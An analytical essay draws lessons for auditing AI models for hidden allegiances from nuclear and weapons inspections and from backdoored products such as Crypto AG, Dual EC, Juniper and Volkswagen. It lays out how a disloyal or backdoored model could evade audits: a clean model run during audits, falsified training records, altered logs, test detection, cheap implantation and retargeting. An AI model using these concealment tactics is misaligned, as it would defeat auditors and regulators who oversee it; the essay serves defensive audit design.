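When IAEA inspectors plan which items to sample, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material, or 20% where a low probability is enough. They usually keep false alarms to 5% or less, according to the agency's 2001 glossary. If detection always led to punishment, a 90% chance of detection would deter any state that faced a penalty of at least a ninth of what it gained by cheating. A 20% chance would require a penalty of four times the gain. But these probabilities apply only to material that a state has declared, and the glossary gives no equivalent figure for finding a secret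 plant.

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, which monitor material between visits. In 2024 it made a similar number of verifications at just over 1,300 sites, or a little more than two per site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, so a typical verification took less than five days.

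The IAEA's safeguards budget for 2026 is about €172 million, at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro. That is roughly €57,000 per verification, even though the budget also pays for laboratories, cameras and satellite images. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic AI audit costs $300,000 or more.

### Iraq, North Korea and the reforms that followed

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. But Iraq had been secretly working on enriching uranium since about 1982, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors did not enter those buildings because, in practice, they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere. An Iraqi engineer defected and described the programme, and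 inspectors soon found the equipment.

Iraq hid its biological weapons for four more years. UN inspectors eventually asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq, and learned that it had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and revealed much more the following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

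North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors under it until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and took samples of its waste. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so they could estimate when the plutonium had been separated, and the samples pointed to several occasions. American satellite images also showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. It later froze its plutonium production for years, but it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

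Inspectors caught North Korea cheating within about three years. But no government was willing to impose a penalty that would stop its nuclear programme, the problem Iklé had raised in 1961.

These two cases persuaded governments that checking declared material was not enough, and the IAEA's board approved new measures between 1992 and 1997. Some, such as looking for tiny particles of uranium wherever inspectors already had access, needed no new legal powers. Others apply only if a state accepts an additional protocol to its agreement with the agency. The state must then declare much more, including its uranium mines and any factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where it has declared no nuclear material.

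IAEA inspectors can enter some locations within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They made 183 of these short-notice visits that year, about 6% of all their verifications.

Since the reforms, the IAEA also tries to establish whether states have undeclared nuclear material. In 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

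### Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union

Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985 without telling the inspectors. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The unfinished plant did not itself violate the rules Iran had accepted, which did not require it to declare a plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors following up the announcement found undeclared experiments and imports from earlier years. In 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had mentioned the plant to the IAEA a few days earlier, probably because it knew that the three countries had discovered it.

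The powers created in the 1990s enabled IAEA inspectors to find particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared places in Iran when they visited in 2019 and 2020, although the activities there had probably taken place more than 15 years before. The inspectors had help in knowing where to look, because Israel had publicly named one of the places, Turquzabad, in 2018, after its agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran.

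Syria accepted the international ban on chemical weapons in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. By 2014, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had found gaps in the declaration. They later found traces of undeclared chemicals in some of their samples. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration without resolving the inspectors' doubts, and investigators found that it had used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors could not freely investigate the remaining questions until the government fell in December 2024.

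The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it while building a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials were suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

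### Treaties that counted missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each country could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

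All these inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, although the ban was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s. This looks like the cheating that von Stengel predicts once inspections run out. But it is only one case, and relations between the two countries had also worsened. The inspectors had been limited to listed sites, so they might have missed the tests even if inspections had continued.

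New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten of those could be at operational bases. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads.

Suppose a country has 500 missiles and inspectors open ten a year at random. If 100 of the missiles carried extra warheads, the inspectors would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of them within a year. If only five did, the chance would be about 10%. The treaty could tolerate missing a few extra warheads because they would hardly have changed the balance between such large arsenals, but a single disloyal AI model in a key ministry could matter a great deal.

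The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year.

### After the inspectors leave

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When that period ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that the two governments were not talking. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

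China has little reason to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). The same article reports that the three presidents agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Satellites can still count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

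Inspectors have also lost most of their access in Iran. According to Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That would contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check this uranium for about a year and a half.

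Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in August 2025, and by November they had visited many of the other sites that the attacks had spared. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to inspect tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, because satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. An interim peace accord in June seemed to provide for access, but an Iranian minister said there were no plans to grant it. By September, Iran was calling routine inspections under continued attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)).

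In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

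Kelly reports that if inspectors return, they will first check whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing. If the seals were broken, inspectors would have to try to reconstruct more than a year of movements from whatever records and uranium Iran chose to show them. Similarly, AI auditors who lost access for a few months could test the model they found on their return, but they could not tell what had run in the meantime unless someone had kept a reliable archive.

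### Who made the discoveries

This table shows who first exposed each violation, and roughly how long it had gone on by then:

| What the state hid | Hidden for | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 9 years | A defector, and inspectors with emergency powers |
| Iraq's biological weapons, after it had promised to declare them | 4 years | Inspectors with emergency powers, using suppliers' records |
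| North Korea's extra plutonium | 3 years | Ordinary inspections |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 17 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Iran's plant near Qom | About 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Iran's old work at Turquzabad and elsewhere | More than 15 years | Israeli intelligence, followed by inspectors' samples |
| Gaps in Syria's chemical declaration | Less than a year for the first gaps | Ordinary inspections |
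| The Soviet biological programme | 14 years | A defector |
| Russia's banned cruise missile | Up to 6 years | American intelligence |

Ordinary inspections were the first to detect cheating in only two of the nine cases. In both, the state had just submitted its first declaration, and inspectors could compare it with physical samples. In the other seven, inspectors mostly confirmed and extended what others had found. This work still mattered, because a claim by an exile group or a spy agency proves little until someone independent has visited the site.

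The table cannot show how much cheating the inspectors prevented, because it would not include a state that considered stealing declared plutonium and decided against it. It would also leave out any state that cheated and was never caught.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose inspectors find no violations at all. Either nobody is cheating, or ten states are and all of them have escaped. If both possibilities seemed equally likely at first, the confidence that a clean record justifies depends on how good the inspectors are:

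| Chance of catching each cheat | Chance that all ten escape | Confidence, after a clean record, that nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 20% | 11% | 90% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 100% |

A clean record is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the inspectors would have noticed cheating. The IAEA can calculate its chance of detecting cheating with declared material but not at secret plants, and AI auditors can hardly calculate theirs for subtle allegiances.

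Even if researchers knew that no country was cheating, they would not know whether inspections were the reason. Most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and many would not have tried even if there had been no inspectors. To learn whether inspections deter cheating, researchers need to compare similar situations with and without inspections, or find out later what a government had secretly considered.

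Around 1990, the Soviet Union was destroying its medium-range missiles as a treaty required, while American inspectors watched. At the same time, it was running an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. Inspections may have made the difference, but missiles are also much easier to find than germs, so the Soviet government may simply have judged that it could hide only one of the two programmes.

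Iraq had highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which inspectors checked regularly. For most of the 1980s it left this fuel alone and spent heavily on a secret enrichment programme, a slower and harder way to get material for a bomb. It began a crash effort to make a bomb from the inspected fuel only after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the war soon ended that effort. The inspections seem to have deterred Iraq from using the fuel until a crisis made detection matter less. No state is known to have built a bomb from material that was under IAEA inspection at the time.

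After the invasion of 2003, an American-led team of more than a thousand people searched Iraq and questioned its officials. The team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it, although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. This is probably the best evidence that outside pressure can stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence for inspections in particular, because Iraq also faced sanctions and air strikes, and because it did not restart the programme between 1998 and 2002, when no UN weapons inspectors were in the country.

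Sceptics can also point to the number of governments that cheated despite inspections. Iraq built its secret programme next to buildings that inspectors visited, and North Korea kept cheating after inspectors caught it. Iran accepted inspections for decades but hid part of its work from inspectors. If these were the governments that most wanted forbidden weapons, inspections failed to deter the states they most needed to deter.

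Both arguments fit the narrower conclusion that inspections deter cheating where inspectors visit and push it elsewhere. Olken suspected a similar shift among the officials who built Java's village roads. Pushing cheating elsewhere still has some value. Iraq's detour took most of a decade and involved thousands of people, any of whom could have talked. An implanter who bribes a data supplier to avoid audits of the finished model also takes on extra costs and another witness, but probably spends far less than Iraq did and involves far fewer people.

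### What carries over to AI

The IAEA assumes that a state which steals material will also try to hide the theft, and its glossaries list ways of doing so. Most have a close equivalent for hidden allegiances:

| Nuclear concealment | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Falsify the accounts of nuclear material | Falsify the training records |
| Borrow material from another plant during an inspection | Run a clean model during an audit |
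| Replace stolen fuel with dummies | Supply a doctored "earlier version" of the model |
| Tamper with cameras and seals | Alter the logs |
| Obstruct the inspectors | Delay an audit by citing trade secrets |

The IAEA treats a refusal of access as a possible sign of cheating that it must resolve, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could also copy weapons inspectors' short-notice visits to undeclared places. The record suggests that it should collect information from outside the developer from the start, since suppliers, defectors and foreign governments provided many of the leads about weapons programmes. To act on such leads, it would need the right to visit data centres or examine models that the developer had not declared.

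The physical side of nuclear inspection carries over much less well to AI. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 leaves the plant 25 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Particles of enriched uranium can survive a clean-up for years, while a developer that deletes every copy of a disloyal model may leave nothing to find. Auditors also can't ignore small changes to a model, because there is no known minimum size for a hidden allegiance. And a disloyal model can start working for its principal as soon as someone switches it on, so auditors have no conversion time in which to catch it.

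AI depends on some things that inspectors can count, such as specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Counting chips could help reveal a large undeclared training run. But Lamerton and Roger needed only about 60,000 conversations to implant an allegiance in an existing model, a job small enough to go unnoticed among a developer's ordinary work.

Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for. Highly enriched uranium in an undeclared building needs an explanation, and a laboratory can confirm what it is. An undeclared AI model is suspicious too, but an auditor who finds one still has to work out whether it has a hidden allegiance, and to whom.

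## Have outside checks caught hidden allegiances in other products?

Cipher machines, firewalls and cars resemble AI models more closely than missiles do. For each of these products, a company sells many copies of a design that buyers can't easily examine, and somebody inside the company can make every copy serve a second purpose. This has happened in several cases, and official testing didn't reveal it.

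### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments. From June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of the company, according to Crypto Museum, and from 1994 the CIA owned all of it. The agencies rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while the University of Warwick puts it at over sixty. In the 1980s, messages from the machines made up roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed, according to press reports summarised by Daily Sabah (2020).

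Buyers could test the machines, but the designers aimed for weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if found. Gizmodo reports that most employees apparently did not know who owned the company. Those who noticed something wrong could do little about it. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines.

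Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. According to the magazine Coffee or Die, he later claimed the machines contained a back door, and the company fired him. After newspapers reported the story, at least half a dozen governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company and kept quiet.

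Proof came in February 2020, when journalists published details from a secret CIA history and a German one. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) remarked that the rigging was hardly news and only the documents were new. The CIA had sold the company two years before that. The principals had therefore collected intelligence for almost half a century, and decades of suspicion had lost them only some customers.

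### Dual EC and Juniper

Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC is a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) championed and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted as a standard in the mid-2000s. It uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together or multiplied by whole numbers to give other points on the curve.

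The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits, then calculates *sP* to get the next secret number. Whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Someone who knows *d* can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits to recover *sQ*, and multiply it by *d* to get *sP*. They can then predict every later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate *d* from the two points, or show that somebody knows it.

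Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. The standard stayed in force, and companies had to use its *P* and *Q* to get the generator federally certified. NIST did not advise against using Dual EC until September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a backdoor.

By then Juniper Networks was selling firewalls that used Dual EC with its own *Q*. The firewalls were supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. Juniper's certification covered the second generator but not Dual EC.

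In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. Whoever knew the matching *d* could then decrypt customers' private network traffic. Juniper discovered unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it in December 2015, after the altered software had been on sale for about three years. Outsiders soon noticed that Juniper's repair restored one earlier value, and the security consultant Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified that value as *Q*, according to CIO.

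The intruder took over an existing mechanism by changing a few numbers, and so didn't have to build a backdoor. An AI model with a hidden allegiance might be just as easy to redirect. A small amount of further training could perhaps give it a new principal, and the original implanter might never find out.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software served only Volkswagen's interests, but it could detect a test, as a disloyal model might. From the 2009 model year, the software in its American diesel cars used signs such as steering wheel position and journey length to detect the official emissions test, and then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

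Regulators certified these cars year after year because the official test followed a published sequence of speeds in a laboratory. They knew the trick was possible, since American regulators had caught several makers of truck engines using it in 1998. A small team at West Virginia University, with a budget well under $100,000, exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars in 2013 and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit, although the same cars passed in a Californian regulator's laboratory.

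Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion, and courts in the United States and Germany have sent some of those responsible to prison.

That penalty would have deterred almost any company that expected it. But Volkswagen later argued in court that the largest previous American fine for comparable violations had been $100 million. Suppose cheating earned a company $1 billion, which it would keep even if regulators caught it. A company expecting a $100 million penalty would then cheat even if punishment were certain, while a 4% chance of punishment would deter a company expecting to lose $30 billion. Likewise, if an AI regulator imposes an enormous penalty that the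 first offender didn't expect, the penalty can deter only later developers.

### Huawei and the centre in Banbury

The British government tried a much deeper check on Huawei, a Chinese company that supplies telephone network equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined its products and their source code, the human-readable form of a program. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the centre's programme of work. From 2014 a board oversaw the centre, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

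No AI auditor has had access comparable to the centre's for as long. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and three evaluations of whole networks, or nearly one person-year of work per evaluation.

Even so, the staff struggled to establish that they were examining the right code. A computer runs a binary, which other software builds from the source code. To check a product, the centre had to build a binary from the code it had inspected and compare it with the one in the network. It first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and redelivered the code in 2017, so the inspectors had been studying incomplete programs for about six years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight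 Board Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than before.

Having the complete code didn't solve the problem. According to the board's 2019 report, Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. One product had passed the comparison by 2018, but no British operator could use that version. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the board's 2020 report, and Huawei promised that from December 2020 everything it sold to British networks would match. AI developers could close this gap with fingerprints and proofs of replies, but they would have to plan for them from the start.

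The centre also had many versions to check. In 2019, four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version separately.

The inspectors found several hundred flaws in 2018 and considerably more in 2019. One was serious enough for Britain to delay giving Huawei the full details until it had assessed the danger. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. But an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. Deliberate flaws can also look accidental, as the designers of Crypto AG's machines intended theirs to, so the inspectors couldn't rule out that someone had introduced one of the hundreds they found on purpose.

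The inspections may also have led some Huawei developers to hide bad code. The NCSC suspected that they were disguising it instead of fixing it. From 2018 onwards the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, and it said it could offer even that only because the centre had come to understand the defects fairly well.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and was broadly satisfied that it could. But the centre still depended on Huawei to supply what it examined. According to the board's 2021 report, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late in 2020, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board thought the late deliveries did no harm, but insisted that the NCSC alone must choose the products.

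The heaviest penalty, Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G networks, followed a change in US sanctions and not anything the inspectors found. The United States tightened its sanctions in 2020, which forced Huawei to redesign products, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about some of them. The government then decided on the removal. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders to 35 operators to complete it by the end of 2027.

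Removing equipment that nobody can check may well be sensible, but it works by blocking suppliers rather than deterring them. A supplier that expects a ban however it behaves has no extra reason to be honest. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the government now wants similar powers over suppliers to energy, water, transport, health and data centres. Ministers would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order. Such an order could protect a hospital, but it could hardly deter other suppliers if they never heard why it was made.

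### The elliptic-curve seeds

Developers can also be innocent and have no way to show it. NIST published a set of elliptic curves in 2000 that now help to secure much of the web. To show that nobody had chosen the curves for a hidden weakness, the designers defined each one using the hash of a 20-byte number called a seed, so nobody could work backwards from a weak curve to its seed. But somebody who secretly knew how to break certain curves could have tried different seeds until one produced a breakable curve.

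The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The usual story was that one of its mathematicians, Jerry Solinas, had made them in 1997 by hashing a sentence that joked about a pay rise. Schneier (2023) reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Solinas tried to reconstruct them to reassure people, but had forgotten the sentence. He died in 2023. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual EC.

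In October 2026 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that a Claude model had worked out where the seeds came from in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the time on a computer's clock, not from a joke. Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

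This is convincing because it leaves little room for choice. The two years in which the NSA could have been working contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allows for 16 possible curves from each second, partly because the program also produces valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why. That makes about a billion options (2³⁰). The attack that critics described would have needed about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. A billion attempts have only about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of producing a particular 20-byte seed by luck, so the match can't be a coincidence.

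Most researchers already trusted the curves, as Anthropic acknowledges, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography. He now recommends the curves over a popular rival, though standards designed to resist quantum computers are about to replace them. If the NSA had kept and published a short program and a few clock readings in 2000, anyone could have reproduced the seeds, which would have prevented much of the argument.

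An honest AI developer could, like the NSA, face a suspicion it can't disprove. If customers leave because of it, the developer loses about as much as it would from a false alarm. Keeping complete records would help protect against this. The developer could also use a public lottery to make arbitrary choices, such as the seed numbers that set a model's starting weights. But knowing the origin of training data would reassure people much less than knowing the origin of a seed, because somebody choosing which documents to include has far more than a billion options. Auditors would still have to examine the documents themselves.

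### Discovery and punishment

Routine certification exposed none of the confirmed cases:

| Case | Time until exposure | What exposed it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | About 50 years | Leaked intelligence histories | Some lost customers |
| Dual EC | A year or two until the first public warning, about seven until NIST acted | Outside cryptographers, then leaked documents | Withdrawal of the standard |
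| Juniper's altered firewalls | About 3 years | The company's own review | No known fine |
| Volkswagen | About 7 years | University researchers | More than €30 billion, and prison sentences |

Certification failed partly because it was predictable. Volkswagen's engineers knew which test to prepare for, and the rules for Dual EC required the numbers that made it suspect. The outsiders who succeeded didn't need permission. The West Virginia team could drive a car anywhere, Shumow and Ferguson could read a published standard, and Weinmann could compare two versions of Juniper's software. An AI regulator could encourage similar work by paying small independent teams and giving them access to developers' archived models.

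The penalties depended on who was responsible and what others could prove. Anyone with the right equipment could repeat the road test that exposed Volkswagen, and courts could fine the company. In the Crypto AG and Dual EC cases, intelligence agencies were responsible, and they had little to fear from foreign customers or their own governments. An AI developer working for its own government might expect similar protection, and fines would then do little to deter it unless another country could impose them.

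As with the weapons violations, the public knows of these cases only because somebody exposed them, so they probably make concealment look shorter-lived than it is. If 100 companies had each hidden something in 1970, and each secret had a 2% chance of exposure every year, 36 would still be hidden in 2020. The 64 exposed by then would have lasted 21 years on average, but the average for all 100, including those exposed later, would be 50 years. The known cases can also make certifiers look less effective than they are, because a test that stops a rigged product before it goes on sale seldom makes the news.
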